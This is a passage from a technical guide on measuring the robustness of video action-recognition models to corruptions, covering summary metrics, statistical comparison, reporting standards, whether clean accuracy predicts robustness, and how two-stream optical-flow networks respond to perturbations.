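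The retained share corrects this but doesn't show how accurate the model is. A network that Yi and colleagues trained only on foggy video had 41.6% clean accuracy and an mPC of 41.8%, so it retained 100.5%. The same network trained on clean video retained only 83.4%, but its mPC was much higher, at 65.8%. The problem is milder in encoders from the last few years. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, V-JEPA 1 retained 87.4% and V-JEPA 2.1 retained 87.2%, although V-JEPA 2.1 was much more accurate.

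Broomé and colleagues call their ratio a heuristic and warn that it is less informative when clean accuracy is poor. They partly address this by saving each model when it reaches the same clean accuracy in training, such as 35%, so that the ratios share a denominator and can be compared directly. A higher ratio is usually better, but in one of their tests, which masks the diver and leaves only the background, a lower ratio is better because nothing relevant to the label remains.

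Guessing can inflate the retained share as well. This hardly matters with 200 classes, where guessing is right 0.5% of the time. But with five classes guessing is right 20% of the time, so a model with 45.8% clean accuracy would retain 44% of it even if the perturbation reduced the model to guessing. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies before dividing corrects for this.

mPC has the opposite weakness from the retained share. It shows how often a model is right on corrupted video, which is what an operator needs to know, but a model can score higher simply because it was better on clean video. The tester should therefore give clean accuracy, mPC and retained share together. The first two are enough to calculate the third, but the retained share alone can't give either of them.

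### Dividing by a reference model's error

mPC also lets the harder corruptions dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, tried to make corruptions of images comparable by dividing each error rate by that of a reference model. For each corruption, they add up the tested model's errors over the five levels and divide by the sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The average of these ratios is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and the reference model scores 100.

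With S3D as the reference, SlowFast's ratio for shot noise is 66.6/49.2 = 1.35 and its ratio for rain is 48.3/48.5 = 0.996. Averaging the ratios over all 12 corruptions gives an mCE of about 105, so SlowFast's error rate is typically about 5% higher than S3D's.

Video research has no standard reference model like AlexNet. Singh and Chhipa (2026), in *MATA*, used Task-Adapter++ as their reference. They tested their own model, MATA, which learns to recognise new actions from very few examples, on Diving48 with five classes at a time and one example of each. They applied five corruptions at levels 1, 3 and 5. MATA's mCE was 44.3, against 57.5 for D²ST, an earlier model of the same kind, and Singh and Chhipa present the difference as evidence of robustness.

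Most of the mCE gap between MATA and D²ST was already there on clean video. Clean accuracy was 80.1% for MATA, 73.8% for D²ST and 45.8% for the reference model, so MATA's clean error was 36.7% of the reference model's and D²ST's was 48.3%. The two models are much closer in the share of clean accuracy they keep under corruption, at 91% for MATA and 88% for D²ST. MATA is more accurate than D²ST under all five corruptions, but its lower mCE mainly reflects better recognition in general.

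Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative mCE, which subtracts clean error from both the numerator and the denominator of each ratio. Its results can differ greatly from those of mCE. An earlier version of their paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), notes that robustness by this measure declined from AlexNet to ResNet, a later and much more accurate design.

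The subtraction can distort the score when the reference model loses very little, because dividing by a small loss gives a large ratio. In Singh and Chhipa's tests, Task-Adapter++ lost only 1.7 points when frames were dropped and MATA lost 5.9, a ratio of about 3.5. Including frame dropping would raise MATA's relative mCE from about 80 to about 134, making it look worse than the reference.

The choice of reference can even reverse a ranking based on ordinary mCE. Suppose that model A misclassifies 20% of foggy videos and 60% of noisy ones, and model B misclassifies 30% and 45%. If the reference model's error rates are 40% and 80%, A scores 62.5 and B scores 65.6, so A ranks first. If the reference model's error rates are 80% and 60%, A still scores 62.5 but B scores 56.3, so B ranks first.

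A tester who uses mCE therefore has to publish the reference model's errors, measured with the same software. Even AlexNet's errors aren't always measured the same way. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that researchers had prepared the image benchmark in slightly different ways, states whose AlexNet figures it uses, and gives the plain average error beside mCE.

### Whether the predictions flicker

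A classifier on a live camera labels one short clip after another. If its output switches between "fight" and "no fight" every second, the operator will soon stop trusting the alarm. Temporal stability measures how little the predictions change over time.

For images, Hendrycks and Dietterich use the flip probability, the chance that a classifier gives different labels to neighbouring frames of a sequence. As with mCE, they divide it by AlexNet's value and average the results over the perturbations. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) points out that consecutive noisy frames are not related in time, so noise needs different treatment.

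Stability alone is a poor target. In *Instant Video Models*, Dutson, Labiosa and colleagues (2025) studied models that process video one frame at a time, for tasks such as estimating depth. They add a penalty for errors to a penalty, weighted by λ, for changes between neighbouring predictions. For a series of τ predictions, they prove that the correct series always has the lowest total penalty if λ is below 1/2. If λ is above τ − 1, repeating the first prediction every time gives the lowest total, whatever happens in the video.

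The same sum works for labels. Suppose a camera records 12 clips and a fight takes place in clips 5 to 8. Model A detects it in clips 5, 7 and 8, so it makes one error and its label changes four times. Model B labels every clip "no fight", so it makes four errors and its label never changes. With λ = 1, A's total is 5 and B's is 4, so B scores better even though it never detects a fight. With λ = 0.4, A's total is 2.6 and B's is still 4. A tester who reports errors and changes separately doesn't need to choose a weight. Reporting the true number of changes, which is two here, also helps because some changes are correct.

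Stable internal features don't guarantee correct labels either. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* blanked out random blocks of video and compared each encoder's features before and after. At the highest severity, VideoPrism's features had a cosine similarity above 0.98 to the originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction, but its accuracy was 2.7%. V-JEPA 2.1's features shifted more, yet it labelled 46.1% of the same clips correctly.

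### How much of a difference is luck

An accuracy p measured on n independent videos has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For S3D's clean accuracy, this is about half a point, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±0.9 points. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* uses 500 videos in its corruption test. With that many, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.0 points and an interval of about ±4 points. Clips cut from the same recording aren't independent, so counting each one toward n makes the standard error too small.

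The formula is unreliable for rates near 0% or 100%, which a model can reach under the strongest perturbations. In a simulated robot task in the same paper, a system built on one encoder completed only 1 of 180 episodes with perturbed input. The formula would give an interval of −0.5% to 1.6%, but a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which the paper uses for its success rates, always stays between 0% and 100%, and here it gives 0.1% to 3.1%.

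An mPC on Mini Kinetics-C averages about 600,000 predictions, but they come from only 10,000 videos. The standard error would be 0.06 points if all the predictions were independent, and 0.5 points if the classifier got each video either right in all 60 versions or wrong in all 60. The real value lies between these. To estimate it, the tester can draw 10,000 videos at random with replacement, keep all 61 results for each one (60 perturbed and one clean), recalculate the scores and repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores gives the interval. This method, called the bootstrap, works equally well for mPC, retained share and mCE.

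Even in the worst of these cases, the 2.6-point gap in mPC between S3D and SlowFast has a standard error of about 0.7 points if the two models' results are treated as independent, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of videos. The standard error doesn't account for the choice of corruptions, and removing only shot noise halved the gap.

A tester who runs two models on the same videos should use a paired comparison. Suppose that, out of 1,000 videos with added fog, models A and B both get 600 right, A alone gets another 90 right, B alone gets another 60 right, and both get 250 wrong. A scores 69% and B scores 66%. If the tester treated these as results from separate sets of videos, the 3-point difference would have a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval from −1.1 to 7.1, so the tester could not rule out that B is better.

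The 850 videos that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the difference in accuracy. If only A is right on b videos and only B is right on c, out of n in total, the standard error of the difference is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n. Here that is 1.2 points, which narrows the interval to between 0.6 and 5.4 points. McNemar's test uses the same 150 disagreements. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 90 to 60 would occur only about 2% of the time.

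A p-value of 0.02 is weaker evidence of a real difference if it is the lowest of 60. Comparing two equally good models on 60 perturbed copies at the usual 5% threshold would give three "significant" differences on average. The tester should choose the main comparison in advance, such as the difference in mPC, or set a stricter threshold for the individual comparisons.

None of these calculations accounts for random variation between training runs. The same architecture trained from a different random seed will usually have a somewhat different accuracy. This variation doesn't matter for a claim about two particular trained models, but a claim about two architectures requires several training runs of each. Broomé and colleagues used five fixed seeds throughout their study.

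### What the report of a test must contain

Robustness figures for video classifiers are still hard to reproduce. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a software framework aimed mainly at adversarial attacks, blames scattered and incompatible implementations, and names frame sampling and the way testers combine scores among the complications. To judge a result, a reader needs:

- the exact model, its training data, and whether it saw any of the test perturbations in training (Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2018 version rules this out for their benchmark);
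- the test videos, the number of them that became unreadable, and the results of any check with human viewers;
- the frame sampling, image size, and number of clips and crops per video;
- the code and settings for each perturbation, the random seeds, and the point in the processing at which the tester applied it;
- clean accuracy on the same videos, and accuracy for every perturbation at every level;
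- the formula for each average, with the reference model's errors if there is one;
- confidence intervals, with a note of whether they cover the choice of videos, the training runs or both.

Readers can check summary scores for mistakes when a paper also prints the full table of accuracies. On Mini SSV2-C, the mPC that Yi and colleagues list for six of their eight models is 1.4 to 2.5 points higher than the average of the 12 accuracies printed beside it. For the other two models, TAM and TimeSformer, the listed mPC matches the average. Recalculating the averages moves TAM from fifth place to third. The paper doesn't explain the mismatch, and it is unclear whether the averages or some of the individual accuracies are wrong.

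Ideally, the tester also publishes the predicted label for every video in every run. For Mini Kinetics-C, that is a file of about 610,000 labels, small enough to share easily. With it, a reader can calculate any of these scores, weight the perturbations to match a particular camera, and make a paired comparison with a model the tester never tried.

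## Judging whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy under perturbation

Using clean accuracy to predict accuracy under perturbation would save a lot of work, because clean scores are already published for most models and a full sweep takes far more computing than one clean test. The model with the best clean accuracy usually also has the best accuracy averaged over many corruptions. Clean accuracy is a less reliable guide to the share of its accuracy that a model keeps, and the best model on clean video can be the worst under a particular perturbation.

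### How equal clean scores can hide different weaknesses

Suppose a test set has ten equally common classes. The background reveals the label in 80% of the clips, the movement also reveals it in 80%, and the two cues fail independently. A model that finds no useful cue guesses the label and is right one time in ten.

Model A uses only the background. It gets 80% of clips right this way and guesses correctly on a tenth of the remaining 20%, so its clean accuracy is 82%. Model B uses only the movement and also scores 82%. If the tester hides the background, A can only guess and drops to 10%, while B still scores 82%. If the tester removes the movement by repeating one frame throughout the clip, B drops to 10% and A still scores 82%.

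Model C can use either cue, so it guesses only when both fail. That happens in 4% of clips, and it scores 96.4%. Model D uses only the background, like A, but it has learned to use much finer details and finds the label there in 96% of clips, so it also scores 96.4%.

| Model | Clean | Background hidden | Movement removed | Average of the two | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: background | 82.0% | 10.0% | 82.0% | 46.0% | 56% |
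| B: movement | 82.0% | 82.0% | 10.0% | 46.0% | 56% |
| C: both | 96.4% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.0% | 85% |
| D: background in detail | 96.4% | 10.0% | 96.4% | 53.2% | 55% |

From A to C, clean accuracy and robustness both rise because the extra cue helps with both. From A to D, clean accuracy rises by the same 14.4 points, but the retained share falls slightly. Whether clean accuracy predicts robustness therefore depends on how a model achieved its clean accuracy, which the score doesn't show.

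A and B have the same average only because the sweep contains one perturbation that hides the background and one that removes movement. With three of the first kind and one of the second, A would average 28% and B 64%.

Real models rely on a mix of cues in unknown proportions, but tests that control the cues can still change a ranking. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* compared frozen video encoders on 21 classes of kitchen action, with a linear classifier on top of each. VideoMAEv2, which was trained to fill in hidden pixels in video, scored 79.2%, and VideoPrism scored 66.8%. The researchers then tried to build a harder test from pairs such as "take plate" and "take cup". VideoMAEv2's features separated these classes better than the ones meant to be easy, because recognising the object was enough to tell them apart.

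They replaced the pairs with 17 others that share an object but have opposite actions, such as opening and closing a fridge. Guessing would get 50%. VideoMAEv2 scored 56.8% and VideoPrism 60.7%, so VideoMAEv2 went from leading by 12 points to trailing by 4 once the object no longer identified the class. The pairs don't test movement alone, because the end of the clip also shows whether the fridge is open or closed.

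### Eight models trained on clean video

Yi and colleagues ran the main experiment on this question in 2021. They trained eight models on unaltered videos from Mini Kinetics and from Mini SSV2, a subset of SSv2 with 87 classes, and tested them on all 12 corruptions. TAM, the least familiar of the eight, is a lightweight network that convolves each frame separately and then combines features from different frames.

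The table gives two values for Mini SSV2-C where the printed summary scores differ from the scores recalculated from the 12 individual accuracies.

| Model | Mini Kinetics: clean | mPC | Retained share | Mini SSV2: clean | mPC, printed / recalculated | Retained share, printed / recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 82.2 | 71.4 | 86.9 | 60.5 | 49.7 / 49.7 | 82.1 / 82.2 |
| 3D ResNet-50 | 73.0 | 59.2 | 81.1 | 57.4 | 46.6 / 44.1 | 81.2 / 76.8 |
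| I3D | 70.5 | 57.7 | 81.8 | 58.5 | 47.8 / 46.1 | 81.7 / 78.9 |
| S3D | 69.4 | 56.9 | 82.0 | 58.2 | 47.0 / 45.3 | 81.8 / 77.7 |
| SlowFast | 69.2 | 54.3 | 78.5 | 48.7 | 38.4 / 36.2 | 78.8 / 74.3 |
| TAM | 66.9 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 61.8 | 45.7 / 45.7 | 73.9 / 73.9 |
| 3D ResNet-18 | 66.2 | 53.3 | 80.5 | 53.0 | 42.6 / 40.8 | 80.3 / 76.9 |
| X3D-M | 62.6 | 48.6 | 77.6 | 49.9 | 40.7 / 39.3 | 81.6 / 78.7 |

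The recalculated values are probably right, because the paper's separate averages for two groups of six corruptions agree with the individual accuracies. For S3D on Mini SSV2-C, the two group averages are 43.2% and 47.3%. Their mean is 45.3%, but the paper gives the mPC as 47.0%.

Yi and colleagues conclude that models with better clean accuracy are also more robust. They find that mPC rises with clean accuracy on both datasets and that the retained share rises slightly. They see the trend most clearly for the six corruptions they call temporal, which depend on a sequence of frames: motion blur, a changed frame rate, two kinds of compression, bit errors and packet loss.

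The paper illustrates the trend by comparing 3D ResNet-50 with X3D-M on Mini Kinetics-C. The text puts 3D ResNet-50 ahead by 10.4 points in clean accuracy, 10.6 in mPC and 13.5 in retained share. The first two figures match the paper's table, but the table gives retained shares of 81.1% and 77.6%, a gap of 3.5 points. The misprint makes the link between clean accuracy and retained share look almost four times as strong as it was for this pair.

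#### What the rank correlations show

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two scores agree on the order of the models. The tester ranks the n models on each score, takes the difference d between each model's two ranks, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

A ρ of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no overall relation. On Mini Kinetics-C, the models rank in the same order by clean accuracy and by mPC, except that TAM and 3D ResNet-18 swap places. Each moves by one rank, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/504 = 0.98.

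| Rank correlation with clean accuracy | Mini Kinetics-C | Mini SSV2-C, printed | Mini SSV2-C, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPC | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| Retained share | 0.79 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The high correlations with mPC are weaker evidence than they seem, because mPC equals clean accuracy times retained share and so depends directly on clean accuracy. On Mini Kinetics, the best clean accuracy is 31% higher than the worst, but the best retained share is only 14% higher than the worst, so the models' ranking by mPC largely reflects differences in clean accuracy. If all eight models retained the same share of their clean accuracy, the correlation would be 1, even though no model would withstand corruption better than the others.

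The share of clean accuracy that a model retains under perturbation is a better test of the claim that better models are more robust. The results support this claim fairly well on Mini Kinetics-C and poorly on Mini SSV2-C.

Eight models are too few to establish whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy under perturbation. The approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.2 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.79, and −0.6 to 0.8 for the correlation of 0.17. These intervals also assume that the models are a random sample, which they aren't. Removing TAM alone raises the recalculated correlation on Mini SSV2-C from 0.17 to 0.75, so most of the apparent difference between the datasets could come from one unusual model.

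#### TAM and TimeSformer

TAM has the best clean accuracy on Mini SSV2, at 61.8% compared with 60.5% for TimeSformer. Under corruption, its accuracy falls to 45.7%, below TimeSformer's 49.7%. TAM is still ahead on six of the 12 corruptions (fog, contrast, both kinds of compression, bit errors and packet loss), so its weakness isn't general.

Rain accounts for most of the reversal. TAM scores 19.2% under rain, the lowest of the eight models, while TimeSformer scores 52.2%. Excluding rain shrinks the gap in mPC from 4.0 points to 1.4, and excluding motion blur as well shrinks it to 0.4. Yi and colleagues suggest that rain hurts models on this dataset because it disrupts information about change over time, but they don't test this.

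On Mini SSV2-C, how well clean accuracy predicts accuracy under corruption varies greatly with the type of corruption. Under compression, bit errors and packet loss, the eight models rank in the same order as on clean video. Under rain, the rank correlation with clean accuracy is −0.24. SlowFast has the lowest clean accuracy, 13.1 points below TAM, but beats TAM by 14.8 points under rain.

Rank correlations partly support what Yi and colleagues say about temporal corruptions. Clean accuracy has a rank correlation of 0.98 with average accuracy under the six temporal corruptions on both Mini Kinetics-C and Mini SSV2-C. Under the other six corruptions, the correlation is 0.93 on Mini Kinetics-C and 0.83 on Mini SSV2-C. But clean accuracy has a correlation of only 0.33 with the share of accuracy retained under temporal corruptions on Mini SSV2-C, so better models stayed ahead under these corruptions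 mostly because they started with higher accuracy.

The eight models form 28 pairs. The model with the higher clean accuracy also has the higher mPC in 27 pairs on Mini Kinetics-C and, with the recalculated values, in 26 on Mini SSV2-C. Among the exceptions, the largest lead in clean accuracy was TAM's 3.3 points over I3D. Clean accuracy on the same dataset is therefore a reasonable way to shortlist models for a camera that faces many kinds of fault, but it would be a poor way to choose one for a very rainy site.

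### Why the dataset changes the answer

Lowering the frame rate reduced the eight models' accuracy by 0.7 to 1.9 points on Mini Kinetics-C. On Mini SSV2-C, accuracy fell by 3.4 points for TimeSformer and by 9.5 to 11.9 points for the other seven. Every model kept at least 97% of its accuracy on the Kinetics videos, while SlowFast kept only 76% on the SSv2 videos.

This matches what Schiappa and colleagues found with their wider set of timing perturbations, which reduced accuracy slightly on Kinetics, UCF101 and HMDB51 and much more on SSv2. On Kinetics400-P, a 3D ResNet kept 97% of its clean accuracy under these perturbations and SlowFast kept 93%. The frame-rate results are less ambiguous evidence than the reversal results, because reversing a clip can change the action it shows, such as turning a push into a pull, and skipping frames doesn't.

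The likely reason is that many Kinetics labels can be identified from objects and surroundings, which stay visible whatever the order of the frames, while SSv2 labels often depend on movement. Packet loss can damage both kinds of evidence, and in tests by Yi and colleagues it lowered accuracy by a similar amount on both datasets, between 6.0 and 8.5 points.

Clean and perturbed accuracy can correlate strongly just because the perturbation has little effect. On Mini Kinetics-C, the rank correlation between clean accuracy and accuracy at lower frame rates is 0.95, mainly because lowering the frame rate barely changed accuracy. The videos rarely required the information in the missing frames, so the correlation doesn't show that the accurate models are good at coping without it. A tester should check how much accuracy fell before interpreting the correlation, and should test timing faults on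 videos in which timing matters.

Timing tests of video-language models, which take a video and a text question, have the same problem. *Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (2025) removed or reordered frames in 200 videos from MVBench, a set of multiple-choice questions. The Gemini 1.5 models lost no accuracy, and the small ShareGPT4Video-8B gained 3.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet lost more, although the Claude models did well in other parts of the benchmark.

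A model that ignores the order of frames loses no accuracy when the order changes, so the small models' results may not show the better temporal robustness that the paper attributes to them. The paper suggests that the Claude models may have lost more accuracy because they rely more on precise timing. With only 200 videos, a gain of 3.2% could also be due to chance. Questions that can't be answered from a single frame would help to distinguish a robust model from one that ignores frame order.

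### What newer models add

The 2021 models were mostly convolutional networks, and all but one are now well below the best clean scores. Newer tests cover stronger models, but few of these tests were designed to measure how clean accuracy relates to robustness.

#### Recognising dives from one example

In their Diving48 test, Singh and Chhipa corrupted only the clips the model had to classify and left the one example of each class clean, as would happen if someone set up a system with good footage and then used it on bad footage.

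| Method | Clean accuracy | Average under five corruptions | Retained share | Retained share when frames are dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-Adapter++ | 45.8% | 38.9% | 85% | 96% |
| D²ST | 73.8% | 64.8% | 88% | 91% |
| MATA | 80.1% | 72.8% | 91% | 93% |

On average, the share of accuracy retained under perturbation rises with clean accuracy. Correcting for random guesses, which are right 20% of the time here, changes the shares to 73%, 83% and 88% and makes the trend stronger. But three methods would fall in this order by chance one time in six.

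Frame dropping is an exception to the pattern. Singh and Chhipa removed one, three or five of the eight frames and filled each gap by repeating the last frame before it. The method with the lowest clean accuracy kept the largest share of that accuracy, even after correcting for guesses (93%, against 87% and 90% for the other two). The dives take place against similar backgrounds, so a method that follows movement poorly will have low clean accuracy, and losing frames will reduce it only a little. This fits the results, but Singh and Chhipa didn't test this explanation.

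#### Large video encoders

The kitchen-video tests in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* included five large encoders and six corruptions at three severity levels. One corruption, the elastic transform, warps the picture as if it were on a rubber sheet. The last column below is calculated from the two retained shares the paper reports.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Retained share, all six | Retained share without elastic | Accuracy under elastic |
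|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 79.2% | 87.2% | 97.2% | about 29% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 74.7% | 85.7% | 93.9% | about 33% |
| V-JEPA 1 | 64.3% | 87.4% | 93.1% | about 38% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 54.0% | 81.0% | 90.2% | about 19% |
| VideoPrism | 34.1% | 66.3% | 70.4% | about 16% |

The rank correlation between clean accuracy and retained share is 0.70 across all six corruptions and exactly 1 when the elastic transform is excluded. The paper reports both sets of figures and argues that the elastic transform distorts the comparison because it pushes every encoder's accuracy towards zero, so the encoders with the highest clean accuracy lose the most.

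That can't be the whole explanation, because under the elastic transform V-JEPA 1 not only kept more of its accuracy than V-JEPA 2.1 but was also about 9 points more accurate in absolute terms. The newer encoder seems to have a real weakness to this transform, at least on these videos. Cameras rarely warp a picture this way, so a tester might reasonably leave the transform out of a practical sweep, but should decide that before seeing the results.

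The same paper compared V-JEPA 2 on SSv2 with TimeSformer and VideoMAE, an earlier relative of VideoMAEv2. VideoMAE and TimeSformer were trained in full on SSv2, while V-JEPA 2 was frozen and only a small classifier on top of it was trained. V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE had almost the same clean accuracy in their full tests, 70.1% and 70.6%. V-JEPA 2 stayed ahead as the corruptions got stronger, and TimeSformer's accuracy fell fastest.

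The paper suggests that training for clean accuracy may make models more fragile, but the three models also differ in size, training data or number of frames. TimeSformer had been the most robust of the eight models that Yi and colleagues tested, so a high rank for robustness only means that a model is more robust than the others in the ranking.

*Later Is Better* (2026), which studies ways to make transformers faster, tested VideoMAE on the spatial corruptions of Mini Kinetics-C. Changes in contrast, brightness and saturation left its accuracy close to the clean value of 76.8%, even though the test used only severity levels 3 and 5. Shot noise, fog and rain still lowered accuracy substantially. In 2021, contrast alone had lowered the accuracy of each of the eight models by between 19.5 and 28.7 points. The two tests may have used different settings, but a corruption that clearly separated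 older models may be of little use for testing newer ones.

#### Video-language models

The strongest evidence for Yi and colleagues' conclusion comes from models that answer questions instead of choosing an action label. *GRAPE-Bench* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 open video-language models on the same multiple-choice questions about clean and corrupted videos, with 12 types of corruption. Clean accuracy ranged from 65.3% to 88.2%, and corruption lowered each model's accuracy by between 7.8 and 11.4 points.

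Rank correlations calculated from their results are 0.99 between clean and corrupted accuracy, and 0.93 between clean accuracy and the share of it retained under corruption. Among the 253 possible pairs of models, a model that led by more than 0.8 points in clean accuracy never had lower corrupted accuracy.

Arithmetic explains only part of the 0.93. If every model lost 10 points, a model that started at 88% would keep a larger share of its accuracy than one that started at 65%. But models with higher clean accuracy also tended to lose fewer points, with a rank correlation of 0.74.

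Clean accuracy and accuracy under perturbation may be so closely linked among the 23 models because the models are similar. Ten come from the Qwen family, and several others are different sizes of one design. Larger and smaller versions of the same model probably rely on much the same cues, so a better clean score is more likely to reflect better recognition in general. The eight networks from 2021 had more varied designs. Even among the 23, the models' ranking on synthetic corruptions didn't always match their ranking on real footage of bad weather.

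Evidence from related models is mixed. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites MMRobust-Bench, which applied 14 visual corruptions across seven benchmarks and found only a weak correlation between accuracy and robustness. How much this conflicts with *GRAPE-Bench* depends on the definition of robustness, since accuracy under corruption and the retained share gave very different correlations on Mini SSV2-C.

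The amount of accuracy a model loses also depends on the test. *Are Video Reasoning Models Ready to Go Outside?* (He, Boo and Yoon, 2026) reports that adding weather, obstructions and camera motion to videos filmed by moving agents lowered accuracy by up to 35%. A model's loss on one benchmark is therefore a poor estimate of its loss on another, even if the models rank in the same order on both.

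An average can also hide the most important failure. *On the Robustness of Temporal Vision-Language Models for Surgical Endoscopy Videos* (2026) tested three models on faults such as haze, packet loss and smoke from cauterising tissue, and reported the worst case as well as the mean. Without further training, the models' performance could collapse under the worst corruptions. A surgical team would need to know which fault causes the collapse and how often it occurs, and they can't learn either from a clean score.

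## Testing two-stream networks

A two-stream network makes one prediction from colour frames and the optical flow computed from them. A fault in the video can degrade either input or both, and the network's overall accuracy doesn't show which. A useful test therefore measures the accuracy of each stream alone as well as of the two together.

### From two inputs to one label

Simonyan and Zisserman introduced the two-stream design in *Two-Stream Convolutional Networks for Action Recognition in Videos* (2014). One of its convolutional networks is an ordinary image classifier that receives a single colour frame, cropped to 224 × 224 pixels, so they could train it first on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs.

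The second network receives only motion. For each pair of neighbouring frames, a separate program estimates the optical flow and stores it as two images, one with each pixel's horizontal displacement and one with its vertical displacement. The flow of L consecutive pairs forms an input with 2L channels, so ten pairs give 20 channels, compared with three for a colour picture. Simonyan and Zisserman subtract the mean displacement from each flow field to compensate roughly for camera motion.

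The softmax function turns each network's raw class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Simonyan and Zisserman combined the two sets of probabilities by averaging them or by training a simple classifier on them. To classify a whole video, they averaged the results over ten crops of each of 25 evenly spaced frames.

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Temporal Segment Networks*, kept the two streams but trained them on short snippets from three equal segments of each video, so that the network learned from the whole video. They combined the streams' scores before softmax and gave flow 1.5 times the weight of colour. Their network, TSN, reached 94.2% on UCF101.

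The streams can also merge before either makes a prediction. Rahaman and Rahman (2026), in *A Heterogeneous Two-Stream Framework for Video Action Recognition with Comparative Fusion Analysis*, credit *Convolutional Two-Stream Network Fusion for Video Action Recognition* (2016) with finding that merging features at the last convolutional layer works better than averaging predictions. In their own comparison of five methods, the best one differed by dataset. A form of attention between the streams did best on UCF11, a small set with 11 classes, and a weighted average did best on UCF50, which has 50. Their colour stream alone scored 95.94% on UCF11 using only the middle frame of each video, so flow had little room to improve the result.

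SlowFast's two pathways both take colour frames, so none of this applies to it, and its large drop in accuracy under shot noise is not evidence about optical flow.

### Why flow could make a classifier more or less robust

Flow leaves out colour and most texture. If two people in different clothes make the same movement, their colour frames differ but their flow is nearly the same. A classifier that uses flow should therefore be robust to unfamiliar clothing, lighting or camera colours.

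The optical flow is computed from the frames. The program that Simonyan and Zisserman used for this assumes that a point keeps its brightness from one frame to the next and that neighbouring points move similarly. Sensor noise breaks the first assumption at every pixel, and compression can erase the fine detail that the program needs to match points between frames. In either case, the classifier receives incorrect flow.

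Optical flow estimates can be wrong even in clean video. In *Using phase instead of optical flow for action recognition* (2018), Hommos, Pintea and colleagues point out that surfaces with little texture, such as water, are difficult to match, and show a clip in which the estimated flow misses the waves around a boat. Rahaman and Rahman think that compression in the UCF11 and UCF50 files degraded their flow estimates and partly explains the limited accuracy of their flow stream.

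### Changing the colours and shuffling the frames

Sevilla-Lara, Jampani and colleagues (2017), in *On the Integration of Optical Flow and Action Recognition*, tested the two streams of TSN separately on UCF101. They changed the colours in two ways. The milder change multiplied each colour channel by a random number between 0.3 and 1. The stronger one turned the frames grey and then recoloured them with a randomly chosen palette. In both cases they computed the flow from the altered frames.

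They also shuffled the input to the flow stream, which takes blocks of five flow fields computed from six frames. In one test, they computed the flow from the frames in their original order and then shuffled the five fields. In the other, they shuffled the six frames before computing the flow. The colour stream takes one frame at a time, so they had no reason to shuffle its input.

| Change to the test videos | Colour stream: accuracy | Retained share | Flow stream: accuracy | Retained share |
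|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.43% | | 86.85% | |
| Colour channels rescaled | 62.65% | 73% | 85.71% | 99% |
| Frames recoloured | 34.23% | 40% | 84.30% | 97% |
| Flow fields shuffled | not tested | | 78.64% | 91% |
| Frames shuffled before computing flow | not tested | | 59.55% | 69% |

Recolouring lowered the colour stream's score by 51.2 points and the flow stream's by 2.6. (The paper's introduction gives the flow stream's loss as 1%, which fits the milder colour change better.) The difference between the streams is strong evidence that flow resists changes in appearance, at least when the change is steady. A recoloured jacket presumably kept its new colour throughout the clip, so the program could still match it from frame to frame. It can't do this with noise or flickering light, which change between frames.

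The results with shuffled frames are more surprising, because the stream was still right about 60 times as often as random guessing even though the flow no longer described any real movement. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues explain that this flow still outlines the shapes of moving objects. They conclude that much of flow's value comes from being unaffected by appearance rather than from capturing motion.

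The fall from 86.85% to 59.55% reflects more than the loss of order. In a random ordering of six frames, neighbouring frames are on average 2.3 frames apart in the original video, and half of the pairs are in reverse order. The program therefore had to estimate larger movements than usual, which is harder, and half of its results pointed backwards.

Networks that don't use flow are about as sensitive to shuffling. Hommos and colleagues compared the TSN result with those of two networks that use the difference between neighbouring grey frames. Shuffling reduced the accuracy of one from 74.3% to 49.4% and the other from 74.4% to 51.4%. All three networks lost between 31% and 34% of their original accuracy. The comparison may not be exact, because Sevilla-Lara and colleagues shuffled only the test videos, while Hommos and colleagues describe training on shuffled input.

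The colour stream's weakness may also be partly due to limited training data, since UCF101 has only about 9,500 training videos. Sevilla-Lara and colleagues cite evidence that networks using only images outperform networks using only flow when the training set is very large. They suggest that such a set contains enough variety in clothing, lighting and background to make flow's invariance to them less useful. A colour stream trained on more varied videos might lose far less than 51 points.

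### How corruption changes the flow

Tests that use colour changes and shuffling don't cover noise, weather or compression. The main corruption benchmarks for video classifiers don't show how a flow-based two-stream classifier performs under these conditions, because the models that Yi and colleagues trained in 2021 and those that Schiappa and colleagues tested take colour frames as input. The closest evidence comes from tests of the programs that estimate flow.

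In *RobustSpring*, Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues (2025) applied 20 corruptions to computer-generated scenes and ran nine flow estimators on them. For each estimator, they measured the average distance in pixels between its flow on the clean frames and on the corrupted ones. Brightness changes moved the flow by 0.2 to 2.7 pixels, while rain moved it by 8.6 to 63.7.

Rain caused flow errors beyond the raindrops themselves. When Oei and colleagues excluded every pixel that the rain had altered, which was about 90% of the image, the score changed by at most 5%. They trace most of the error to the area around the altered pixels. A classifier that learned to ignore the drops would still receive wrong flow for the people behind them.

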